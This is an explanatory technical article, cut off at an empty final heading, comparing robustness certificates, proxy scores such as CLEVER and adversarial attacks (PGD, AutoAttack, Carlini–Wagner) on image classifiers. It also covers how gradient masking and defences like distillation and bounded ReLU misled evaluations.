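# Do better robustness certification scores mean better resistance to adversarial attacks?

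## What certificates, scores and attacks each measure

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In the best-known example, an attacker adds faint noise to a photograph of a panda. A person sees no difference, but an image classifier (a model that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes) now labels it a gibbon. Researchers have also built adversarial examples for speech recognition and text. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, describe the decade after researchers discovered adversarial examples in 2013 as a cat-and-mouse game between people who publish defences and people who publish stronger attacks.

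Certification is an attempt to end that game. A program called a verifier tries to prove, for one input at a time, that no change up to a stated size alters the network's answer. A network's certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and that the verifier can prove safe in this way. Many researchers train networks to raise this number, or prune them (remove weights or channels to make them smaller) to raise it. Others raise scores that stand in for a proof and take less computation. An engineer who picks the network with the higher score presumably wants one that is harder to fool, including by attack methods that had no part in the score. Judging whether the higher score means this requires distinguishing several numbers that are all called robustness.

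### Threat models and minimum distortion

No classifier can withstand every change, since an attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a panda with one of a gibbon. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In work on certification, the goal is usually any misclassification, and the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights. The capabilities vary from one threat model to another. They are the set of changes the attacker may make, and "threat model" in this literature often means just that set.

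Most papers define the set by a limit $\epsilon$ on the size of the change $\delta$, measured with a norm. $\delta$ has one entry for each number in the input. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute value among these entries. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of $\delta$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The two norms allow quite different attacks. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, the attacker may change every number by up to 8 steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. Under an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, the attacker may change one number by half its full range, or all of them by a little over 2 steps each. Changing all of them by 8 steps would give an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times that limit.

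Instead of fixing a limit and asking whether an input survives, one can ask how large a change it takes. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define the minimum distortion of an input $x_0$ as the size of the smallest change that alters the predicted class $c$:

$$\Delta_{p,\min}(x_0) = \min\{\|\delta\|_p : c(x_0+\delta) \neq c(x_0)\}.$$

An input is robust at limit $\epsilon$ when the network classifies it correctly and its minimum distortion is greater than $\epsilon$. True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that meet both conditions. Computing it exactly means searching a space of thousands of dimensions around every test input, which is rarely feasible, so researchers bound it from above and below.

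### Attacks give an upper limit

An attack is a search for one harmful change. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took as their main tool. It needs a loss $L$, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and the gradient of that loss, which gives the direction in which a small change of the input raises it fastest. For an $\ell_\infty$ limit each step is

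$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right),$$

where $y$ is the correct class, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves the point back into the allowed set whenever a step has left it. The search starts at the original input or at a random point near it, and repeats.

If PGD finds a misclassified point, the input is not robust, but if it finds none, a better search might still find one. Accuracy under attack, the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly after the attack, is therefore always at least as high as true robust accuracy.

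Robust accuracy measured with PGD can be much too high. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces some of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and others to its usual loss function, cross-entropy. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant doesn't change its predictions, but it can shrink the gradient of the cross-entropy loss until the computer rounds it to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow and can miss adversarial examples that still exist. This is one form of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are useless for finding its adversarial examples.

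Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that stays the same when the class scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the input that changes the model's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An input counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. Croce and Hein offer the suite as the minimum test for a new defence and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

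Attacks also serve as a training method. In adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulate it, the network's parameters $\theta$ solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right],$$

with $S$ the set of allowed changes. PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training on the altered inputs lowers the result. The weak point is the approximation: the training lowers the loss at the points PGD finds, and a different search may find worse ones.

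Making adversarial examples slower to find does not make a defence more robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives the example of two defences, where generating an adversarial example takes one second on the first and ten seconds on the second. The two are equally robust because their minimum distortions are the same.

### Verifiers give a lower limit

A verifier analyzes the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. If the smallest margin over all allowed changes to the input is positive, none of those changes can alter the network's prediction.

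Given enough time, a complete verifier can always determine the sign of that smallest margin. The problem is NP-complete, so the time may grow exponentially with the size of the network. An incomplete verifier solves an easier problem by computing a lower bound on the smallest margin. If the bound is positive, the input is proven robust. If it is negative, either the input is not robust or the verifier was too loose to show that it is (Li, Xie and Li, 2020, *SoK*).

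Current tools combine bounding with case splitting. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), passes bounds through the network layer by layer. If the result is inconclusive, it splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. Each run ends in a proof, a counterexample or no answer within the time limit, and only proofs count towards certified accuracy. Even a complete verifier therefore behaves like an incomplete one when its time is limited, as *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) observes. Timeouts on inputs that are robust make certified accuracy too low, but a sound verifier never makes it too high.

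### Reasoning from the two limits

For one network, one set of test inputs and one threat model, it follows that

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

In an invented example, two networks are tested on the same 1,000 images. The verifier proves network A robust on 200 images, and the network gets 400 wrong, with or without an attack. Its robust accuracy is therefore between 20% and 60%, with 400 images undecided. The verifier proves network B robust on 350 images, and the network gets 500 wrong, so its robust accuracy is between 35% and 50%, with 150 images undecided.

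B has the higher certified accuracy and A has the higher accuracy under attack, but neither score settles which network is more robust. If more than 300 of A's undecided images are robust, A's true robust accuracy is above 50% and A is more robust than B, whatever the status of B's undecided images. If fewer than 150 are, A is below 35% and B is more robust. Anywhere between, the answer also depends on B's undecided images. A stronger attack could settle the comparison by breaking another 260 of A's images, which would put A at 34% at most, below B's proved 35%. A longer verifier run could settle it the other way by proving another 310 robust, which would put A at 51% or more, above B's maximum of 50%. One network is demonstrably more robust than another only when its lower limit is above the other's upper limit.

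Now suppose that B is what became of A after a round of training meant to raise certified accuracy. The score has gone up by 15 points. Write $R$ for true robust accuracy, $U$ for the share of inputs that are robust but unproved, and $M$ for the share that are fragile but that the attack missed. Then

$$\text{certified accuracy} = R - U, \qquad \text{accuracy under attack} = R + M.$$

Certified accuracy rises if $R$ rises, and it also rises if $U$ falls. The first change makes the network harder to fool. The second only makes it easier to prove things about. Two quite different histories fit the invented figures:

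- $R$ went from 25% to 45%. The network became much harder to fool, and the attack had been missing a great many of A's weak points.
- $R$ went from 55% to 40%. The network became easier to fool, while the unproved share fell from 35% to 5%.

If the attack is a strong and varied suite, $M$ is probably small for both networks, so the drop in accuracy under attack from 60% to 50% is evidence for the second history. However, no theorem guarantees that $M$ is small, and assuming so is a judgement about the attack.

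It is easy to lower $U$ alone. For example, a network might contain two copies of the same internal unit, one added to the output and the other subtracted, so that they always cancel. A crude verifier that tracks each unit's range separately does not account for the cancellation. If the unit can take values from 0 to 2, the verifier computes a range of −2 to 2 for the difference. Deleting the pair tightens the bounds and so may raise certified accuracy, but the network still computes the same function and every minimum distortion stays the same.

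Training can deliberately make a network easier to verify. Many networks consist of ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. A complete verifier may have to consider two cases for every ReLU whose input can change sign within the allowed set, so the number of combinations can double with each such unit. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, add a training term that reduces the number of ReLUs whose inputs can change sign, so that more proofs finish in time. They note that a network can have high true robust accuracy but low provable accuracy simply because verification is slow.

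Certified accuracy also depends on whether the verifier matches the training. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Cascading Robustness Verification* that a network trained with one kind of bound can lose certified accuracy merely because it is checked with another. Certified training lowers a provable bound on the worst-case loss. According to De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, the usual view in the field is that it makes networks easier to verify but less resistant to actual attacks. Experiments are needed to test whether this holds in general.

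### Scores that are neither limit

Some scores, called proxy scores, are neither lower nor upper bounds on true robustness. For example, the CLEVER score of Weng and colleagues estimates a lower bound on minimum distortion from gradients sampled around the input. Unlike a proved lower bound, this estimate can exceed the minimum distortion if the sample misses the place where the network's output changes fastest. CLEVER can therefore be too high or too low, whereas certified accuracy can only underestimate true robustness and accuracy under attack can only overestimate it. A proxy score may track true robustness well or badly, but a rise in it proves nothing by itself.

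### Unseen attacks and transfer

An unseen attack is one not used in training, pruning or scoring the network. It may be a stronger attack within the threat model, such as PGD with more steps, or a random search where the developers had used only gradients. It may also fall outside the threat model, because the change is larger, is small only in a different norm, or is of a kind that such norms don't describe well. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built attacks of this last kind in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. These attacks add fog or snow to a picture, optimised to mislead the classifier while the true label stays the same.

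A certificate guarantees very little against attacks outside its threat model. Guarantees for different norms overlap somewhat, because the largest entry of a change never exceeds its Euclidean length. A proof for an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 therefore also covers every change with an $\ell_2$ length up to 8/255, or about 0.03, but an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 is about sixteen times that. Carlini and colleagues add that a successful attack outside the stated threat model is useful to know about but does not count as breaking the defence, which was never claimed to resist it.

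If a sound verifier certifies a correctly classified input $x$ at limit $\epsilon$, the network gives the correct answer at every point within $\epsilon$ of $x$. This holds however an attacker finds a point, and whatever the attacker's knowledge or computing power. No attack within the threat model, present or future, can therefore push accuracy on the test set below certified accuracy. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses this fact to check the proofs by running AutoAttack on certified networks, since an accuracy under attack below the certified figure would reveal a mistake somewhere.

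The guarantee has conditions. Some certificates, such as those for randomly smoothed classifiers, hold only with a stated high probability. Proofs also usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. For example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ comes to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that a verification result that is correct in exact arithmetic can be wrong for the network that actually runs.

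Carlini and colleagues also stress that a proof covers only the inputs tested. For new inputs from the same source, the guarantee is statistical. With 10,000 independently drawn test inputs, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95% confidence that the expected certified accuracy on new inputs is at most about 1.2 percentage points below the measured accuracy. Mangal and colleagues prove that accuracy against any norm-bounded attacker is at least this expected certified accuracy, provided that inputs of different classes are at least $2\epsilon$ apart and that changing an input by up to $\epsilon$ never alters its true class.

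Even when every condition is met, the certificate guarantees a minimum accuracy but not an improvement over the old network. No allowed attack can push B's accuracy below 35%, while the proved minimum for A was only 20%. Yet if the second history is the true one, the best possible attack leaves A with 55% and B with 40%, so the network with the better certificate is easier to fool. Here, a gain on a score "transfers" if it comes with a gain in resistance to attacks that the score did not use. (This differs from a "transfer attack", which crafts adversarial examples on one network and tries them on another.) For an unseen attack within the threat model, a higher certified accuracy guarantees transfer only when it exceeds the old network's accuracy under that same attack.

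## The CLEVER score and the defences it misjudged

Weng and colleagues published the CLEVER score (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) in 2018 because a fragile network can look robust when it is tested with a weak attack. CLEVER uses only gradients at random points and involves no attack. Weng and colleagues suggested that it could serve as a "security checkpoint for unseen attacks". Since the score uses no attack, every attack counts as unseen, and the experiments published with it are a simple test of whether better scores carry over to better resistance. The networks and defences in those experiments are now dated, but the reasons why the score went wrong apply to other networks too.

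### The margin-over-Lipschitz bound

A traveller who is 100 km from a border and never drives faster than 50 km/h cannot cross it in under two hours. CLEVER rests on the same reasoning. Take an input $x_0$ that the network assigns to class $c$, and pick another class $j$. If $f_i(x)$ is the network's score for class $i$, the margin of $c$ over $j$ is

$$g(x) = f_c(x) - f_j(x).$$

The function $g$ is positive at $x_0$, and an attacker who wants the model to answer $j$ must bring it down to zero. The distance the input must move depends on how fast $g$ can fall.

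A Lipschitz constant of $g$ is a number $L$ that limits this speed: $|g(x)-g(y)| \le L\|x-y\|_p$ for every pair of points. A local Lipschitz constant has to satisfy the inequality only near one input, here inside the ball of all points within distance $R$ of $x_0$. For a smooth function, the smallest such number is the largest gradient norm in the ball,

$$L = \max_{\|x-x_0\|_p \le R} \|\nabla g(x)\|_q, \qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

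$q$ is 2 when the attacker's limit is in the $\ell_2$ norm and 1 when it is in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. In the $\ell_\infty$ case, the absolute values of the gradient's entries are added together, because the attacker can change every pixel at once and gains something from each.

Now compare $x_0$ with a changed input $x_0+\delta$ inside the ball. The inequality gives

$$g(x_0+\delta) \ge g(x_0) - L\|\delta\|_p,$$

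and the right-hand side is positive as long as $\|\delta\|_p < g(x_0)/L$. No smaller change can turn the answer into $j$. Doing this for every wrong class and keeping the smallest result gives a lower bound on minimum distortion:

$$\beta = \min\left\{\min_{j\neq c} \frac{f_c(x_0)-f_j(x_0)}{L_j},\; R\right\}.$$

The cap at $R$ is necessary because $L_j$ describes the network only inside the ball. Hein and Andriushchenko had derived the same bound for smooth classifiers in 2017 and given a formula for the constant in networks with one hidden layer. Weng and colleagues used one-sided slopes to extend the proof to ReLU networks, which have kinks where no gradient exists.

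With a correct $L$, this bound is a real certificate, but $L$ is hard to find. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, note that exact computation is NP-hard in general, and according to *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022), one exact method handled only networks of up to tens of neurons. Multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input takes little computation and gives a valid $L$, but one usually so large that the certified distance is close to zero. Overestimating $L$ in this way only weakens the certificate, whereas underestimating it makes the certificate invalid.

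### From sampled gradients to a score

CLEVER replaces the true maximum with an estimate. For one image and one wrong class, the algorithm runs as follows, with the settings that Weng and colleagues used throughout:

1. Draw 1,024 points uniformly at random from the ball of radius $R = 5$ around the image.
2. Compute the gradient norm of the margin at each point, and keep only the largest of the 1,024.
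3. Repeat until there are 500 such maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima.
5. Read off the distribution's upper end point and use it as $L$.
6. Divide the margin at the image by $L$, and report the result or $R$, whichever is smaller.

The fourth step comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and record temperatures. A theorem of Fisher, Tippett and Gnedenko states that if the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Gradient norms in the ball have an upper limit, which points to the reverse Weibull family, whose cumulative distribution is

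$$G(y) = \exp\left\{-\left(\frac{a-y}{b}\right)^{k}\right\} \text{ for } y<a, \qquad G(y)=1 \text{ for } y \ge a.$$

The fitted $a$ is the value that no draw should exceed. It is usually a little higher than the largest gradient norm in the sample, so the fit partly accounts for larger norms that the sampling missed.

Suppose a network scores a picture 4.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and 1.0 for ship. The margin over dog is 1.5. For dog, the batch maxima lie between 2.6 and 2.9 and the fitted curve ends at 3.0, so the score is 1.5/3.0 = 0.5. The margin over ship is 3.0, but the curve for ship ends at 10, so the score is 0.3. The untargeted CLEVER score is the smallest score over all wrong classes, which here is 0.3. If the curve for dog had ended at 0.2, the quotient would have been 7.5 and the algorithm would have reported 5.

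The ball could also contain a tiny region, one part in 100 million of its volume, where the gradient norm of the ship margin reaches 30. The true bound would then be 3.0/30 = 0.1, but the 512,000 random points would all miss the region with a probability of about 99.5%, leaving the score at 0.3. An adversarial example at distance 0.2 is then quite possible, and an attack that follows the gradient may find it easily because, unlike random sampling, it heads for steep places.

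Random points also fall in an unhelpful part of the ball, because in many dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies just under its surface. Images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, and in 784 dimensions the inner ball with 90% of the radius holds less than one part in $10^{35}$ of the volume. With $R = 5$ in the $\ell_2$ norm, practically every sampled point therefore lies at a distance close to 5 from the image. Weng and colleagues found adversarial examples for MNIST at average distances of only about 1.1 to 2.6 with the stronger of their two attacks.

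A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checked the fit by comparing the fitted curve with the sampled maxima. On 10 of the 11 networks, the test rejected the curve for at most 2% of images. On the other, an MNIST network with a defence called bounded ReLU, it rejected the curve for up to 6.7%. A good fit shows that the curve describes the sampled gradients, but it is no evidence about regions that the sample missed.

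The theorem doesn't strictly apply to ReLU networks. A ReLU network is linear within each of a finite number of regions, so its gradient norm takes only finitely many values, as Weng and colleagues prove for one hidden layer. As batches grow, the maximum approaches the largest of these values, and its distribution doesn't converge to a reverse Weibull curve. In practice there are so many regions that the curve still fits well.

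### The tests on 11 networks

Eight of the networks Weng and colleagues used were small, four for MNIST and four for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Each set of four had a network with a single hidden layer, a seven-layer convolutional network, and two more versions of the convolutional network, each with a different defence. One defence was defensive distillation, which trains a network on an earlier network's output probabilities instead of plain labels. The other was bounded ReLU, which caps the usual unit's output at 1, giving $\min(\max(x,0),1)$. The remaining three networks, ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and MobileNet, were public classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

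The main attack for comparison came from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Instead of searching within a fixed limit, as PGD does, it looks for the smallest change that works. It minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\ell(x'),$$

where $\ell$ falls to zero as soon as the attacker's chosen class has the highest score, and a search over $\lambda$ balances the two terms. Weng and colleagues also ran I-FGSM, a close relative of PGD for the $\ell_\infty$ norm. For each image they attacked towards a random wrong class, towards the class the network thought least likely, and towards the runner-up, which is usually the easiest to reach. The attacks succeeded on every image, so the average size of the change is a fair summary of each attack's result.

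A true lower bound on minimum distortion can never exceed the attack's figure on any image, and so not on average either. The $\ell_2$ averages for the convolutional networks were:

| Network | CLEVER, least likely class | Attack distortion, least likely class | CLEVER, runner-up | Attack distortion, runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no defence | 1.257 | 2.377 | 0.987 | 1.504 |
| MNIST, distillation | 1.532 | 2.644 | 1.330 | 1.542 |
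| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 3.312 | 2.349 | 1.583 | 1.404 |
| CIFAR-10, no defence | 0.156 | 0.836 | 0.123 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR-10, distillation | 0.347 | 2.065 | 0.220 | 0.296 |
| CIFAR-10, bounded ReLU | 0.140 | 0.407 | 0.052 | 0.152 |

On MNIST, bounded ReLU multiplied the CLEVER score for the least likely class by 2.6, to an average of 3.312, while the attack succeeded with a slightly smaller change than before. The score is meant to be a lower bound on the distance to an adversarial example, but the attack found examples at an average distance of 2.349. The score was therefore at least 41% too high, and a better attack would find even closer examples. The score also exceeded the attack distance for random classes (2.565 against 1.923) and for the runner-up class (1.583 against 1.404).

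The score also failed as a lower bound on undefended networks. With the runner-up class as target, the single-hidden-layer network for MNIST had an average score of 1.383, but the attack distortion was only 1.128. For the equivalent CIFAR-10 network, the score was 0.599, more than double the attack distortion of 0.262. Both networks used a smooth activation function, and their maxima passed the fit test on every image.

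Weng and colleagues correctly wrote that CLEVER is smaller than the attack distortions "in most cases". But in the same experiments, they rejected an older method, which estimates Lipschitz constants from the slopes between pairs of points, because its bounds exceeded the attack distortions. CLEVER fails the same test on bounded ReLU, although the older method did far worse, with a quotient of nearly 10 for the undefended MNIST network.

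After defensive distillation, the CLEVER score and the attack distortion rose together in some tests but not in others. On MNIST, the $\ell_2$ score for the least likely class rose by 22% and the distortion by 11%. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, they moved in opposite directions. With the runner-up as target, the score rose from 0.070 to 0.091, while the change that I-FGSM needed fell from 0.211 to 0.165. On CIFAR-10, the score roughly doubled, and the distortion rose by 57% for the runner-up and 68% for random classes. The distortion rose more for the least likely class, from 0.836 to 2.065, partly because the attack missed smaller changes that would have worked. I-FGSM, which isn't designed to minimise the $\ell_2$ change, succeeded with 1.540 on the same network.

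CLEVER did best on the bounded ReLU defence on CIFAR-10. Its score and the attack's distortion both fell for all three kinds of target, and Weng and colleagues correctly concluded that the defence did not work there. On CIFAR-10, CLEVER ranked all three convolutional networks in the same order as the attack did.

For the ImageNet networks, Weng and colleagues also counted violations image by image. With the least likely class as target, the $\ell_2$ score exceeded the Carlini–Wagner distortion on 4% of images for MobileNet and ResNet-50 and on 25% for Inception-v3. The Inception-v3 rate was 23% for random targets and 15% for runner-up targets. They point out that the excess was small in these cases. The rates are minimums, because a stronger attack could expose more images on which the score is too high. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm they found no violations, but the scores were several times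 smaller than the attack distortions, so a violation would have required a very large error.

That gap also weakens the case for using the score to anticipate unseen attacks. Weng and colleagues proposed that a large gap between the score and an attack's distortion hints that a better attack exists, and that a small gap suggests the attack is nearly optimal. But a large gap can just as well come from a loose bound, since the largest gradient in the ball may lie far from any path an attacker would take. A small gap is weak evidence that an attack is nearly optimal if the score can be too high.

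### What became of the two defences

Carlini and Wagner had already defeated both defences, starting with distillation, by the time the scores appeared in print. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explains why distillation had stopped earlier attacks. The method trains the network with its class scores divided by a "temperature" $T$, for instance 100, and removes the division when the network is in use. During training, the network compensates by making its class scores about $T$ times larger. On MNIST, the sum of the scores' absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482 on average.

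This inflation of the scores cut the success rate of an existing attack, which changes a few pixels at a time, to 0.45%. Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by $T$ again before computing gradients, and made two other small changes. The attack then succeeded on 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, so distillation had added no security. Their attack paper from the same year reports a 100% success rate on networks with and without distillation.

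Inflated class scores cannot by themselves raise the CLEVER score. Multiplying all the class scores by 100 multiplies both the margin and its gradient by 100, so their ratio stays the same. The higher CLEVER scores for distilled networks must therefore come from a real change in the shape of the function or from an error in the estimate, and the experiments don't show which.

The evidence on bounded ReLU is clearer. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, rebuilt the defence and ran their existing attack on it, with random target classes and 1,000 test images. The attack succeeded every time. With bounded ReLU alone, the average distortion rose from 2.04 to 2.14 on MNIST and from 0.56 to 0.58 on CIFAR-10. The full defence also adds random noise to the training images, which brought the figures to 2.58 and 0.67. Carlini and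 Wagner say adversarial training raises the distortion by much more. In Weng and colleagues' MNIST test with random targets, the distortion fell from 2.005 to 1.923. Bounded ReLU therefore changed the distortion on MNIST by 5% or less in two separate experiments, while the CLEVER score more than doubled, from 1.227 to 2.565.

A likely explanation is that a bounded unit's output is constant for inputs above 1 as well as below 0, so its gradient is zero in both ranges. Random noise of size 5 may push many units into these ranges, making the sampled gradients smaller than those nearer the image, where an attack begins. Weng and colleagues did not test this, but they observed that this network's score, unlike most of the others, still changed noticeably as they took more batches.

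### Goodfellow's staircase

In gradient masking, the gradients may be close to zero, too noisy, or point the wrong way, whether or not the designer intended it. Weng and colleagues hoped CLEVER would avoid the weaknesses of attacks, but it also depends on gradients. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) uses a simple construction to show that CLEVER is also vulnerable to gradient masking.

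Start with an ordinary undefended network $g$ that small changes easily fool. In front of it, place a function that rounds every pixel up to the next of $c$ levels:

$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil cx \rceil}{c}, \qquad f(x) = g(h(x)).$$

With $c = 255$ this is about the precision at which computers store images, so $f$ classifies pictures as $g$ does and is about as easy to fool. But the graph of $h$ is a staircase, flat everywhere except at the jumps, and a random point lands on a jump with probability zero. Every gradient CLEVER samples is therefore zero, so the estimated Lipschitz constant is also zero and the score goes to its cap, the best possible value.

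Goodfellow notes that CLEVER is meant only for functions with a Lipschitz constant, which a staircase lacks because it jumps. He therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp that takes up a fraction $w$ of the step. The function is now continuous and has a Lipschitz constant, so the theory applies. As $w$ shrinks, the slope of the ramps grows as $1/w$, so the true bound goes towards zero. But the chance that a finite sample hits a ramp also goes towards zero, so the score stays at its maximum.

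For real images the ramps would have to be extremely narrow, because a random image has a non-zero gradient if even one of its pixels lands on a ramp. If ramps cover a fraction $10^{-11}$ of each pixel's range, then with 784 pixels and 512,000 samples there is about a 0.4% chance that any sample hits one. The example proves that no guarantee is possible, but it does not show how often CLEVER misjudges ordinary networks.

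Goodfellow's second argument is closer to practice. A computer stores numbers with finite precision, so every function it computes is either constant or changes in small jumps, and the non-constant ones do not, strictly speaking, meet CLEVER's condition. A more practical problem is that a network's units can saturate. A sigmoid unit, which squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1, may be so far along the flat end of its curve that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Brendel and Bethge had found in 2017 that this makes attacks fail. CLEVER does not detect it, so a high score cannot show whether a network is robust or its gradients are merely masked.

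### The reply

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, answered with two arguments and two extensions. The first argument is that CLEVER always works with the raw class scores, before softmax turns them into probabilities, so saturation at the output, the kind that distillation produces, does no harm. This is right, but Goodfellow's worry was about saturated units inside the network, such as bounded ReLUs, and taking gradients from the raw scores doesn't help with those.

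The second argument is that CLEVER samples widely around each image. Some defences distort gradients only close to the image, and a small random step escapes the distortion, so CLEVER's samples will probably escape it too. Again, the argument covers only one kind of masking, here local masking, and doesn't apply to the staircase, which is flat everywhere.

For the staircase itself, Weng and colleagues borrowed a technique from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The program runs the network with the rounding step in place, but when it computes gradients it treats that step as if it returned its input unchanged:

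$$\nabla_x f(h(x)) \approx \nabla f \text{ evaluated at } h(x).$$

Since rounding barely alters an image, the substitute gradient is close to the gradient of the network behind the rounding step. The test used a 121-layer DenseNet for ImageNet, with two input transformations that mask gradients: cutting each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and JPEG compression. For random targets, the average score was 0.356 without a transformation, 0.262 with fewer bits and 0.278 with JPEG. Scores for the other targets fell by similar proportions. Without the substitute gradient, the scores for the reduced-bit network would have reached the cap, so the technique does remove the falsely high scores.

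The other extension, second-order CLEVER, also uses the rate at which the gradient itself changes. For a function with two derivatives, with $\gamma$ the margin at the image, $b$ the gradient norm there, and $a$ the largest norm of the matrix of second derivatives in the ball,

$$g(x_0+\delta) \ge \gamma - b\|\delta\| - \tfrac{1}{2}a\|\delta\|^2.$$

Setting the right-hand side to zero and solving for the distance gives the new bound, $\left(-b+\sqrt{b^2+2a\gamma}\right)/a$, again capped at $R$. The program computes $b$ directly, but it estimates $a$, again as an end point, from random samples. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with smooth units, the two versions gave similar averages of 0.057 and 0.051 for the least likely class, and 0.024 and 0.026 for the runner-up. These were well below the attack distortions of 0.310 and 0.101, respectively. The extension can sharpen the estimate for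 some images, but it doesn't address masking, because the second derivatives of a staircase function are also zero almost everywhere.

Weng and colleagues concluded that they had remedied Goodfellow's concerns. They argue that CLEVER is for designers who know how their network processes its input and can deal with a masking layer. That is a reasonable defence for a rounding step that someone added on purpose, and Goodfellow had granted that sensible estimates are possible if the user knows what is hiding the gradient and can work around it. But the substitution requires someone to identify the layer at fault and have a harmless replacement for it. When masking arises by accident during training, designers don't know in advance which layer to replace.

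They also suggest that Goodfellow's problem arises only when someone estimates gradients from small differences in output, as an attacker without access to the network must, and not when the gradients are computed exactly. But the gradient on the flat part of a ramped staircase is zero, so computing it exactly also gives zero. The reply includes no new tests of bounded ReLU, the defence that CLEVER had misjudged in their own table, or of the single-hidden-layer networks that broke the bound without a masking layer.

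### Later measurements and the view in 2026

*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) made it possible to check CLEVER's estimates against the true Lipschitz constant, at least on networks small enough to compute it exactly. CLEVER's estimate was 37% too low in one test and 28% too high in another. For a fixed margin, these errors make the CLEVER score 59% too high and 22% too low, respectively. Fast-Lip, a method that computes proven upper bounds, overestimated the constant by 63% and 388% in the same tests. It was less accurate than CLEVER, but its upper bounds can't overstate robustness, and it ran more than a thousand times faster.

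The same paper found that the errors of estimation methods grew during training. It argues that such estimates are too unreliable to support broad claims about how training affects the Lipschitz constant. This is also a problem for comparing CLEVER scores before and after a round of training, because a higher score may reflect only a change in the estimation error.

Reviewers describe CLEVER consistently. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeated Goodfellow's objection and called it a soundness problem. Luo and colleagues wrote in their 2026 review that methods like CLEVER scale to large networks and often give tight estimates, but provide no formal certificate. Luo's doctoral thesis, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2025), includes the review as a chapter, so the two count as one opinion. "Often tight" is a fair description of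 many of the 2018 results, but it doesn't identify which scores to trust.

CLEVER remained easy to use because IBM's open-source library for attacks and defences, described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), includes it as one of a handful of robustness metrics. The library correctly labels it an estimate. A proof requires replacing the estimated Lipschitz constant with a proven upper limit. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* obtains such limits by passing bounds through the gradient computation, much as a verifier passes them through the network. Researchers also train and prune networks to make these limits smaller.

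## Training networks to be provable with interval bounds

Verifiers rarely succeed on networks trained without verification in mind. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, gave a current verifier 1,000 seconds per image on adversarially trained seven-layer networks, and it proved none of the first ten images robust. To make networks easier to verify, certified training computes a provable bound at every training step and adjusts the weights to improve it. Most current methods use one of the crudest bounds, interval bound propagation (IBP).

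### How intervals widen

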